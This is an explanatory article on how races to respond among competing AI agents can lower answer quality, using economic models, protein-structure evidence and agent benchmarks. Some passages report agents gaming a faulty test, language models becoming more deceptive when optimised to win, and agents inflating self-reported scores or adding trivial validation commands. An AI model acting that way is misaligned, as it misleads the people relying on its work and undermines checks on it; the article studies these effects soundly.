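# Races to respond among competing AI agents and their effect on answer quality

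## What a race to respond is and how it can lower quality

A race to respond is a contest in which an AI agent raises its chance of winning a task, trade or reward by responding before its rivals. An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or code editor. Spending more time on an answer usually improves it, so a rule that favours early responses may also favour worse ones. How often that happens depends on the rule and on how well anyone checks the answers.

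Suppose an online shop's checkout stops accepting one brand of card. The owner posts the fault on a marketplace and offers $40 to the first agent whose patch passes the shop's automated tests. Five agents start work. After four minutes, one submits a patch that makes the card work again and passes the tests, and it is paid. A second agent had reached the same patch by then but kept checking, and at nine minutes it finds that the patch breaks refunds, which the tests do not cover. Its corrected version earns nothing because the money has already gone to the first agent.

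The shop owner is the requester, meaning the person, firm or agent that posts a task and chooses among the responses. Each competing agent has an operator, who picks the model, sets its time budget and pays for the computing whether or not the agent wins. A platform usually connects the two sides and holds the money. Latency is the time an agent takes to respond after receiving the request, which was four minutes for the winner here. Answer quality is how correct, complete and honest the response is, regardless of its speed. The shop's reward is winner-take-all, which means one response earns the full sum and the others earn nothing.

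### Rules for choosing the winner

In the purest form of race, the first agent to claim a task gets it, before any agent has done any work. Some marketplaces for agents offer jobs of this kind. *Comparing 5 AI Agent Freelance Marketplaces in 2026*, a post on one marketplace's own blog, lists as a drawback of its site that jobs with automatic acceptance go quickly. This is weak evidence, but one would expect jobs to go quickly when the first agent to claim them gets them.

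The shop used a different rule, under which the first response to pass a quality gate wins. The gate is the shop's test suite. Among responses that pass, only speed counts, so an agent gains nothing from being better than the tests require.

A requester can instead wait until a deadline and take the best response. An agent that finishes an hour early then has no advantage over one that finishes a minute early, though speed can still matter when many tasks share one time limit. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a coding competition in which every team's agent runs on the same base model and repairs faults in public software projects, one after another. A repair counts only if it passes hidden tests. The run is limited to 12 hours, so a slow agent never reaches the last tasks.

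Computing time costs money, so choosing the lowest bid gives operators a reason to shorten the work, just as choosing the first answer does.

Finally, the requester or platform can compute a score. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated job market in which the platform ranks bids by reputation and price. With q for the agent's reputation and x for its price as a fraction of the posted budget, the score in their main experiments is proportional to

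q^0.6 · x^(−0.4)

before the platform adds some random noise. Halving the price multiplies the score by about 1.32, enough to beat a rival whose reputation is up to 59% higher. Response time does not enter the formula. EvoMap, a live network on which agents publish and reuse instructions for solving problems, also scores submissions. As Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, explain, agents there compete for posted bounties with one winner each, and the platform combines a language model's evaluation with its own quality index, the agent's track record and votes from other agents.

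*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses markets in which agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers, and then collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer.

### Why time improves an answer, and why the gain shrinks

An agent with more time can reason through more steps, look up evidence it would otherwise guess at, test its answer before sending it, and start again if its first approach fails. The benefit of starting again is the easiest to quantify. *MarketBench* (2026), a study of AI agents as market participants, considers a requester who runs two agents on the same task and accepts a successful output from either. If the agents succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The same arithmetic applies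 to repeated attempts by one agent. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, two attempts raise the overall chance to 64%, three to 78% and four to 87%, so the second attempt adds 24 percentage points and the fourth adds fewer than nine.

Real gains tend to be smaller than this, for two reasons. An agent's attempts are not independent, because an agent that has misread the task will misread it again. The agent must also recognise a good attempt, which is hard on many tasks.

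The harm from a race depends on where on this curve the agents stop. An answer may lose almost no value if an agent skips a tenth minute of work, but it could lose most of its value if the agent stops after the first. The average effect can be misleading, though, because late checking often changes nothing but occasionally catches something serious, as with the shop's refunds.

### Four channels from speed pressure to lower quality

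**Agents cut work short.** The longer an agent works, the longer it runs a preemption risk, the chance that a rival finishes first. If the reward goes to the first acceptable response, an agent that weighs this risk will stop earlier than it would alone. Agents can already control how much work they put in. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) ran a market of 25 language-model agents that hired one another for coding, data and document work. The winning contractor chose how capable a model to use and how much reasoning effort to allow, paid for both, and kept whatever it saved. The hiring agents could spot excellent work and failures, but among tasks that scored above zero and below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. A contractor could therefore expect little extra pay for turning in mediocre work instead of poor work. The pressure in this market came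 from cost, since the hiring agent picked the contractor before the work began, but preemption risk would also push agents toward less capable models and less reasoning effort.

Speed can spread even if no agent decides to hurry, because operators keep the agents that win. If fast and slow agents start in equal numbers, each fast agent is one and a half times as likely to win as each slow one, and operators resize their fleets in proportion to wins, the fast share rises from 50% to 60% after one round and 88% after five. This happens even though no individual agent changes how long it works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such forces selection pressures and distinguishes them from competitive pressure, which can exist even where nothing adapts. Its examples include developers and users who replace agents based on their performance after deployment.

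Liu and colleagues tested faster replacement of agents. Their standard market removed the poorest agent every six rounds and copied the wealthiest. When they replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the standard rate, both output quality and agents' wealth fell sharply. They describe this condition as a compound stress test. The result makes it plausible that harsh selection damages quality. But agents survived based on wealth, not latency, so the test doesn't show whether selection for speed does so at the rates operators would use.

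**Agents overstate what they can do.** A requester who must choose an agent before seeing its work has to rely on the agents' claims, which take only seconds to write. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win simulated competitions for audiences. In the sales setting, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. None of these competitions was timed, so the finding concerns the pressure to win in general. A race adds to the problem by leaving the requester less time to check the claims.

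On EvoMap, a submission can rank highly on claims alone. The platform's quality index relies heavily on figures that agents report about themselves, such as their confidence and the number of lines of code they changed. Ye and colleagues uploaded paraphrased abstracts of academic papers, which didn't solve anyone's problem, and attached the most favourable figures the scoring formula allowed. The index ranked these uploads above about 75% of the solutions that the platform had approved for display.

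**Easily produced responses can exceed the requester's capacity to check them.** If a response takes almost no effort to produce and might win, an operator has reason to send many. The requester can't check any more than before, so they may check each one less carefully, check only a sample, or take the first that looks passable. Agents acting for requesters may already tend to take the first passable response, a tendency called first-proposal bias.

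EvoMap paid agents credits mainly for publishing, which encouraged them to add about 1.6 million items to its shared library in the period that Ye and colleagues studied. Other agents never downloaded 98% of these items. Each general instruction set was supposed to include commands to validate it, but 66% had none and another 18% had trivial ones that would always succeed, such as printing a line of text. Agents competed for a single prize only in the bounties, which drew about 1.3 submissions each on average, and only 18% of bounties had a winner. So far, a shortage of usable answers seems to be a larger problem in the bounties than an excess of submissions.

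### Inaccurate, dishonest, or badly selected

Answer quality includes both accuracy and honesty, and haste can damage one without the other. The quick patch for the shop was inaccurate, but the response was still honest if the agent noted that it had not tested refunds. If the agent wrote "fully tested" instead, the response was also dishonest. Five more minutes of work would have fixed only the inaccuracy, because an agent with plenty of time can still lie about its results.

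In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code solely to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Models differed considerably, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. No agent in these experiments was racing a rival, but the sentence about acceptance is very close to what a requester announces when it promises payment to the first response that passes a check.

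Vaid's set-up also shows that an agent making a mistake is a different problem from a market selecting a worse agent. The honest agents' code was correct, but a requester who relied on the faulty test would still have paid the cheats. The shop had both problems. One agent overlooked refunds, and the payment rule then rewarded it ahead of an agent that had not overlooked them. A better model might have prevented the oversight, but only a different rule or a better test would have sent the money to the second agent.

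Buyers who care only about correctness can still favor a less accurate agent. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who spread 500 factual questions over six language models. Each user shifted toward models that had answered correctly and away from those that had not. GPT-OSS, the least accurate of the six on the same questions, received 12.8% of the traffic, while the slightly more accurate Gemini 2.5 received 8.6%. With so few users, chance probably explains much of that gap, but chance in early encounters also affects real newcomers.

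### Where such races occur

Races to respond arise most directly in marketplaces where agents look for paid work, several of which opened in 2026. On June 10, NEAR AI (2026) announced its Agent Market, where a requester posts a task with a budget and agents propose a price and a timeline. The requester picks a proposal, the money goes into escrow (a third party holds it until delivery), and the chosen agent does the work. If the two sides disagree about quality, another AI agent rules on the dispute. Agents can compete on speed by promising faster delivery or by submitting proposals earlier, although the announcement does not require requesters to favour early proposals. The crypto exchange OKX launched a similar service at the end of June. Requesters there pay only when results arrive, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work* (2026).

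These markets still have little activity, and outsiders can see little of it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents on public blockchains. Only 15.7% of the agents registered on Ethereum, one of those blockchains, stated a concrete function. The tasks run off the blockchain and leave almost no public trace, so nobody can yet use blockchain records to measure how often the fastest agent wins or how good its work is.

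The same kind of race occurs outside job markets. Automated traders race for prices, and some make their money through latency arbitrage, which means trading on an outdated price before whoever posted it can withdraw it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a counterpart among personal assistants, "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain over things like hotel rooms faster than their users could follow.

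### When speed or competition helps

A fast, incomplete answer can still be more useful than a complete one that comes later. The shop loses sales every minute its checkout is down, so the owner might sensibly prefer a patch that restores most payments now to a complete one tomorrow. Speed can also be a sign of ability. An agent that knows the software well will find the fault sooner and may fix it better, so across different agents the faster answers could be the better ones, even though any single agent would do better with more time. Comparing fast and slow winners cannot separate the effect of ability from the effect of time, so a test has to vary the time given to the same agent.

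Competition also has benefits, because it lets a requester find an agent better suited to the task. In the market that Liu and colleagues built, completed work was of higher quality than when agents had to do their own tasks, and each completed task yielded 1.58 times the surplus (the value of the work, adjusted for quality, minus its computing cost). An early start also doesn't always keep later competitors out. Kim and colleagues introduced Qwen3, the most accurate model in their comparison, halfway through one simulation, and it took 36% of the traffic in the second half.

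The effect on quality seems to depend largely on what determines the winner's pay. Chiu and colleagues compared two contracts in their simulated job market. Under a flat fee, agents earned money for winning jobs and had little immediate reason to do them well. When the platform multiplied the fee by a measure of delivered quality, agents spent more of their time on training and the market produced more value. The simulated platform could measure quality exactly, unlike the shop owner, whose test suite ignores refunds.

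## Why a reward for being first shortens the work

The second agent in the shop example lost $40 because it spent five more minutes checking its patch. An operator who expects such losses will set a shorter time budget. Scientists face a similar choice, since whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) modelled that choice in *Race to the Bottom* and tested the model on thousands of protein structures.

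### The decision to stop

A worker, such as a scientist or the operator of an agent, chooses a working time m. The quality of the work, Q(m), rises with m, quickly at first and then more slowly. The reward is proportional to quality, but a worker who finishes second gets a share s of what the same work would have earned in first place. Under winner-take-all, s is zero. Rewards also lose value with delay, at a discount rate r.

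The worker cannot see how far a rival has got, or even whether there is one. A rival has entered with probability g. If so, the rival is equally likely to start at any moment from Δ time units before the worker does to Δ units after.

When a worker has no rival, more work improves the answer at the proportional rate Q′(m)/Q(m), where Q′(m) is the speed at which quality is rising. It also delays the reward, which reduces the reward's value at the proportional rate r. The worker stops when these two rates are equal.

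A rival adds a second cost of waiting. Suppose the rival has certainly entered and both plan to work equally long, so that each wins half the time. The rival's start lies somewhere in a window 2Δ wide. If Δ is one time unit, working 0.01 units longer cuts the worker's chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%, which is 1% of its value. Extending this to an uncertain rival and a second prize, the online appendix to *Race to the Bottom* derives a stopping rule that, with the first prize set to 1, reads

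Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(1 − s) / (Δ · [2 − g(1 − s)])

The added fraction is the preemption risk, scaled by how much the worker loses by coming second. Gains from further work shrink over time, so the left side falls as m rises, and anything that raises the right side makes the worker stop sooner. The right side is higher when the gap between the first and second prizes is wider, when a rival is more likely, and when rivals start closer together. Close starts matter because each extra moment of work then covers more of the times at which the rival might finish. The chance of a rival and the size of the second prize enter only through the product g(1 − s), so halving the chance of a rival has the same effect on working time as raising the second prize from nothing to half the first.

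The size of the first prize does not appear in the rule, but it affects the earlier stage when workers decide how much to invest in getting a project started. More valuable projects attract more investment, which makes a rival more likely and so shortens the work. The model therefore predicts that the most valuable projects get the poorest execution. Hill and Stein present this entry stage as their main departure from a 2017 model by Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti, in which workers also let ideas mature at the risk of a rival finishing first. Hill and Stein also let second place earn something, whereas the earlier model was winner-take-all.

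### A worked example

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Let quality after m time units be Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), which is 0.63 after one unit, 0.86 after two, and approaches 1 as m grows. Let the discount rate be 0.1 per unit. For this curve, quality at the stopping point is 1/(1 + k), where k is the right side of the rule.

| Situation | Working time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
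| Certain rival, starts within 1 unit, second place earns half | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Certain rival, starts within 1 unit, winner-take-all | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Certain rival, starts within 0.1 units, winner-take-all | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When an agent works alone, k equals the discount rate of 0.1, and quality is 1/(1 + k), or about 0.91. Under winner-take-all, a rival that is certain to compete adds 1/Δ to k. If Δ is one unit, k rises to 1.1 and quality falls to about 0.48. If Δ is a tenth of a unit, k rises to 10.1 and quality falls to about 0.09.

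The requester gets the answer sooner, but the race still reduces its value by more than a third. After discounting for delay at the same rate, the lone worker's answer is worth 0.72 and the winner-take-all answer 0.45. A lone worker with a discount rate of 1.1 would stop at exactly the same moment as the racing worker, so this race suits a more impatient requester, for whom an answer loses two thirds of its value with each unit of delay, which might be close to the situation of a shop whose checkout is down.

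The formula breaks down when workers start very close together and are unsure whether they have a rival. Suppose a rival is 50% likely and would start within 0.1 units. If both workers followed the formula, they would stop at a quality of 0.23, and each would expect to earn 0.16 of the full prize. Either could expect 0.36 instead by working the full 2.40 units and hoping that nobody else had entered. No single working time is therefore stable, and the workers have to vary theirs unpredictably. Since each can always expect at least 0.36 by working the full time, neither would stop at a quality below about 0.37. Uncertainty about whether a rival exists therefore limits how far quality falls, even when starts are nearly simultaneous.

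Nobody has fitted this model to AI agents, so applying the example to them is an inference. Agents alerted by the same message start almost together. If an agent needs ten minutes to reach a quality of 0.63, then 0.1 units is one minute, and a marketplace could easily notify every agent within a few seconds. An agent may also have more than one rival, as in the shop, where each of the five agents faced four others. If all four were certain to compete and their starts varied independently by up to a full unit, the same calculation would give a quality of 0.20 instead of 0.48.

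But the winner depends on when rivals finish. In the model, two workers who choose the same m take exactly the same time, so all the uncertainty about who finishes first comes from when they start. Agents that start together can still finish minutes apart, because they run on different models, wait in different queues and try different approaches. That variation would have the same effect as a larger Δ. The figure of 0.09 is therefore most relevant to near-identical agents, such as several copies of one model with the same tools.

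### Evidence from protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by growing protein crystals, passing X-rays through them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit the models in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that calculates or verifies standard quality measures for each one. Hill and Stein could therefore measure how well scientists had done the work separately from how important the result was.

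They combined three measures into one index. Resolution is the fineness of detail in the X-ray data. R-free measures how far the model departs from the data, about a tenth of the total, that the scientist left out of the fitting. Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means the model is wrong there.

Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known at the start, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They compared high-potential projects (90th percentile) with low-potential ones (10th percentile), using 16,215 first-of-their-kind structures from ordinary university and industry labs. They counted a project as raced if a second team had already deposited its own version when the first one came out. About 6% of low-potential projects were raced,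 and high-potential ones were over 60% more likely to be. Projects typically took 1.8 years. Scientists finished high-potential projects more than two months faster than low-potential ones, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the quality index.

The result for quality is more reliable than the result for time. The archive records when scientists collected their X-ray data but not when they began growing crystals, which can be the slowest step. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, a quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

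Adjusting for protein size, a strong predictor of quality, shrank the gap by only about 10%, but important proteins could still be harder to solve in other ways. A better check came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other labs, and cared less about being first. The quality of their work declined less on high-potential proteins than that of other labs, whereas difficulty alone should have produced an equally steep decline in both. The difference between the two kinds of lab implies that competition lowers the quality of high-potential projects by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens them by more than four months.

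These teams also show that labs can finish sooner without rushing the work. On average they deposited structures over a year earlier than other labs, probably in part because they seldom stopped to write a paper, which adds nothing to the structure. Their structures were about as good as those of other labs on low-potential proteins and better on high-potential ones.

In the most direct test, structures that had actually been in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations lower in quality than the rest, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and that actual races are a poor measure of that threat. This fits the model, in which a worker hurries even if the feared rival never existed. Hill and Stein therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other organisms. The extra competition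 was associated with work that took about two months less and was 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This estimate assumes that human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality.

A randomised survey avoids this difficulty. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and varied what they were told about it. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they were probably alone. They also planned 3.4% fewer checks on an index of six, with a drop of between 5% and 10% for the more substantial checks, such as repeating key experiments. Planned time therefore fell by about a third, much more than the number of checks, perhaps because much of the extra time had little value or because the index doesn't measure how carefully people carry out the checks.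 Competition shortened the planned work in all ten fields surveyed, which had 8,237 respondents in total. The projects were imaginary and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted responded, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### What it costs to repair rushed work

Other scientists eventually improved many of the rushed structures. Judging each protein by its best structure, Hill and Stein find that later work closed about 75% of the quality gap they attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

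Redoing structures was also expensive, because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein give two ranges for the total cost since 1971, both in 2024 dollars. The narrower range, $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, uses a fixed cost of $120,000 per structure and varies only the number of repeats, from 18,963 under the strictest definition to 54,816 under the loosest. The wider range, $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, also varies the cost per structure from $80,000 to $160,000. The lower ends are easier to defend, because the loosest definition counts every repeated structure, including those that improved nothing, and because some repeats would have happened without any race. Hill and Stein offer the figures only as an order of magnitude.

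Rushing does less damage when the next worker can build on what exists. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who surveys the egg proteins of 350 species instead of 700, leaving someone else to add the missing species without redoing the first half. Agents probably produce some work that others can build on and some that they can't easily reuse. A developer can extend a patch that handles card payments but breaks refunds, but a research summary full of unchecked claims may take as long to verify as to rewrite.

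### How fast methods spread when nobody hurries

Hill and Stein's scientists decide to stop early. Selection needs no such decision, as with operators who simply keep the agents that win. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation of this process with 100 laboratories. Each has a fixed level of effort e between 1 and 100, and the chance that it begins a new study in a given round is

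1 − 0.2 · log₁₀ e

In a simulation of competing labs, careful labs run fewer studies but make fewer false discoveries. One hypothesis in ten is true, and only positive results on new hypotheses get published. After each round, an old lab closes and a successful one founds a new lab that inherits its methods with small random changes. Although no lab changes its methods in response to incentives, average effort falls over the generations and false discoveries become more common.

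According to the model's formulas, low-effort labs gain mostly because their errors go undetected, and only slightly because they work faster. A lab with effort 75 wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests, and one with effort 15 wrongly confirms 20%. The low-effort lab runs 22% more studies but publishes about two and a half times as many papers, because its false positives get published like any other result. About 69% of its papers are false, compared with 36% for the high-effort lab. For agents, this suggests that selection for speed does the most harm where quality checks miss wrong answers.

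The decline also occurs when selection is less extreme. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, which describes a follow-up model, includes one set of simulations in which labs reproduced in proportion to their publications, and the results were only slightly less dramatic. In the original model, heavy penalties for results that failed to replicate slowed the fall in effort but did not stop it. In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged a coding error in the runs where labs' replication rates could evolve, and reported that their conclusions still held.

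Whether science has evolved this way is less clear. If careers select for quantity, recent researchers should be producing more than their predecessors did. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, tested this with publication records from science, engineering and health fields. Researchers who started in 2011–2014 put their names on 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years than those who started in 1996–1999, but the number of authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher changed by −9% to +8%, depending on the field, and no field showed a consistent increase across methods of analysis.

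This removes one piece of evidence often cited for the selection model but does not refute the model. Leibel measured output, not the quality of the papers or the effort behind them. The study also leaves out psychology, the field whose weak methods did much to prompt the model, and selection could have had most of its effect before 1996. In *Is scientific reform an unwinnable arms race?*, Munafò and Davey Smith (2026) argue that low-value manuscripts are swamping journals. That could be true even if each researcher produces no more than before, but their paper is an opinion piece about the volume of papers and cannot settle the matter.

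*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated selection among scientists who race to be first with a statistically significant result. A larger sample makes a study more reliable but takes longer to collect, which raises the risk that someone else publishes first. Over the generations, the population moved toward smaller samples and less reliable research. Higher start-up costs for each study weakened the effect. Agents can usually start a task for almost nothing, so start-up costs probably don't limit the effect for them.

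### A race in the laboratory

The protein data come from real careers and the selection results from simulations. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of the incentive. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) had students guess whether most of the 25 covered tiles in a grid were yellow or blue. Players could uncover one tile per second before guessing. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one.

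Some students played alone for 20 minutes. They already had a reason to be quick, because an early guess let them move on to the next grid. Others played the same grids against the recorded choices of an earlier player and scored nothing if that player had guessed correctly first. The competing students uncovered fewer tiles before guessing and were less accurate.

Competition might have had a compensating benefit if it made people work harder. In a second version, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could gather information faster by working harder. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made them do so, though the result was inconclusive. The experiment confirms the basic mechanism in people who had no scientific reputation at stake and could win only a few dollars.

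### Paying second place

Raising the second prize increased quality from 0.48 to 0.70 in the worked example because it reduced how much an agent loses by finishing second. If both finishers earned the same, quality would return to the lone worker's 0.91. The requester does not have to spend more in total, because only the ratio of the prizes affects working time. The shop owner could have split the $40 into about $27 for the first working patch and $13 for the second. The owner would then have received the second agent's corrected patch, and the agent would have been paid for it.

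The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have agreed not to penalise a paper because another team published the same finding shortly before. In simulations by Tiokhin and colleagues, larger rewards for results published second reduced the pressure to use small samples. Tiokhin nonetheless told Biocompare, in *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, that such protection does not by itself guarantee high-quality research.

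A second prize may change little until people trust it, because workers respond to the prize gap they believe exists. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists tend to think the costs of losing a race "are catastrophic when they're probably not". With software, an operator could also enter two copies of the same agent and collect both prizes, a problem that laboratories do not have. A second prize that does not depend on quality also rewards anyone who copies the first answer.

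Hill and Stein discuss another remedy, ending the race before the main work begins. In the early decades of structural biology, scientists usually left a protein alone once another team announced that it had grown crystals, so that team could take its time. The custom faded as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Marketplaces that give a task to the first agent to claim it have a similar rule, which in the model would restore the full working time. But an agent can claim a task online just by responding quickly, whereas a team that has grown crystals has done something difficult and can probably finish the job.

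### From scientists to software

Hill and Stein's results should hold in other fields under three conditions: competitors must agree on which projects are valuable, losing must set a competitor back, and quality must come from steady work more than from lucky breakthroughs. A marketplace that posts a price for each task and pays one winner meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on the task. An agent checking a contract clause by clause improves its answer steadily, while one looking for the cause of a software fault may have nothing useful until it finds the cause. Stopping the second agent early could leave the requester with no answer instead of a slightly worse one.

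In the model, better work earns proportionally more, even for the winner, whereas the shop pays $40 for any patch that passes its tests. The model still applies if Q is the chance of passing, but it then describes only the quality that the tests can detect.

Scientists set their pace according to how much they want credit and fear losing it. An agent has no career to protect, and how long it works may depend largely on a budget set by its operator or on habits acquired in training. The model therefore applies more naturally to operators than to agents. Telling an agent that it has rivals might speed it up, slow it down or have no effect, and results from human subjects cannot show which.

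Unlike scientists, operators can also run repeated attempts in parallel, which improves quality by using more computing power instead of more time. This would ease the trade-off between speed and quality where the operator can recognise a good attempt, but each entry would use more computing power, and every losing operator would have wasted it.

Finally, repairs may take far less time and money. Improving a protein structure took years and roughly $120,000, while a requester who doubts an agent's answer can often commission another within minutes. That helps only if the requester notices the problem. Biologists could see from the archive's quality measures which structures needed more work, but the shop owner may not learn that refunds are broken until a customer asks for one.

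## What language-model agents lose and gain by answering faster

An operator who expects a race has to decide where its agent will save time. A language model writes its reasoning and its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an agent's latency is roughly

tokens written × time per token + time spent waiting for tools

An agent can answer faster by using a smaller model or lower numerical precision, both of which reduce the time per token. It can also reason less, which produces fewer tokens, or make fewer tool calls, which reduces waiting. Any of these changes can make answers worse, and the loss of quality ranges from almost none to almost total.

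### Ways to buy speed

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, timed several versions of one open model, Qwen2.5, that differ in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The version with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) responded in 203 milliseconds, while the 14B version took 1,302 milliseconds, even when spread over two graphics cards. Smaller versions tend to miss patterns that larger ones catch, which matters more in some tasks than in others.

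Lowering precision keeps the same model but stores its numbers in fewer bits, rescaling them to fit a narrow range and then rounding them. Going from 16 bits to 8 cut the 14B model's response time to 801 milliseconds, usually with almost no loss of quality. At 4 bits it took 489 milliseconds, but its output was useless. Kang and colleagues therefore combined 8-bit and 4-bit layers. They ran each layer at 16 bits and at 4 bits on the same text, measured how far the outputs differed, and used 4 bits only in the layers where the difference was smallest.

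Reasoning often takes thousands of tokens, so cutting it can save the most time, but cutting it indiscriminately badly hurts performance. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a token limit and forced it to answer when the limit ran out. It scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a forced stop usually left it without a usable move. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write long reasoning, scored 0.39 under time pressure. Training can make the cuts more selective. In *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), further training taught agents to skip reasoning they did not need. On a shopping benchmark, they used 56.6% fewer reasoning tokens and succeeded 8 percentage points more often. The extra training probably also made them better at the shopping tasks, so the higher success rate may not come from the shorter reasoning.

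An agent that makes fewer tool calls collects less evidence. It might, for example, skip a test that would have shown that an online shop's refunds were broken. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran programming contests in which agents spent credits from a fixed budget on tokens, hints and local tests. Halving the budget cut the top agent's score from 13.2 to 8.3, while doubling it brought no improvement. The budget covered reasoning as well as testing, so the result does not show how much of the loss came from fewer tests.

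An operator can also split the work among several agents. Zhou and colleagues compared three teams of coding agents. The team set up to finish as fast as possible scored 3 after spending much of its budget on messages between its members. A second team worked cautiously, one step after another, and scored 8 but took 300 minutes. The third team adjusted its approach to the remaining budget and also scored 8, in much less time.

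### A reward that depends on when the action lands

Most tests of AI agents wait for the agent to finish. Kang and colleagues built two that do not. If an agent observes the situation at time t and spends Δ deciding on an action a, its total reward is

Σ R(a, E(t + Δ))

where E(t + Δ) is the state of the environment when the action takes effect. A decision that was right for the situation at time t may be worthless by then.

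The first test, HFTBench, simulates high-frequency trading by replaying second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares. Each agent starts with $10,000 and decides whether to trade when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%. The simulated exchange ranks agents by response time and gives faster ones better prices. This advantage shrinks linearly as response time increases.

The second test is the fighting game *Street Fighter*, in which a character stays open to attack while its agent decides. Kang and colleagues matched compressed versions of the 3B model against the 16-bit original, which took 349 milliseconds per response.

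| Layers at 4 bits (rest at 8) | Trading, 14B: response time | Daily return | Fighting, 3B: response time | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.14% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.52% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not reported | not reported | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.93% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0.00% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0.00% | 153 ms | 0.0% |

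The original 14B model, at 16 bits, took 1,302 milliseconds to respond and earned 17.20%. The best trader was the 713-millisecond version, which took 45% less time and was slightly less accurate. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 4.55 to 4.92 between the 801-millisecond and 713-millisecond versions. At 623 milliseconds, perplexity reached 6.71 and profit had fallen by half.

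Model size mattered more than speed in trading. The slowest 14B version made money, while a 7B model that responded in less than half the time lost 3.28%. Cutting the 7B model's response time to 394 milliseconds increased its loss to 12.94%, because its trades were bad, even though it got better prices.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Another version of the 7B model, with more rounding, ran 8 milliseconds faster still and lost only 7.25%. Neither the extra speed nor the extra rounding is likely to explain an improvement of almost six points, so luck probably shifts these results by several points, and the difference between 23.14% and 26.52% could also be luck. In the fighting game, each win rate comes from 40 matches, so 80% and 72.5% are only three matches apart. The collapse at higher compression is much too large to be chance.

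The collapse in the fighting game is partly due to the game's limit of about five actions per second, or one every 200 milliseconds. An agent that responds faster than that gains nothing from the extra speed, but the rounding still lowers the quality of its answers. In a wider ranking of all model sizes, the fastest model, at 142 milliseconds, finished well behind the 3B model. The slowest, the 14B model at 16 bits, came last.

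These tests show that giving up a little accuracy for speed can help an agent in a race and that giving up a lot can ruin its results, but they don't show the best balance between speed and accuracy in a real market. Kang and colleagues chose the price penalty for lateness themselves, and a steeper one would favour faster models. The trading test covers two stocks on one day, 5 August 2024, when share prices fell sharply around the world. The models also date from 2024, and real trading races are far shorter.

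### A clock without rivals

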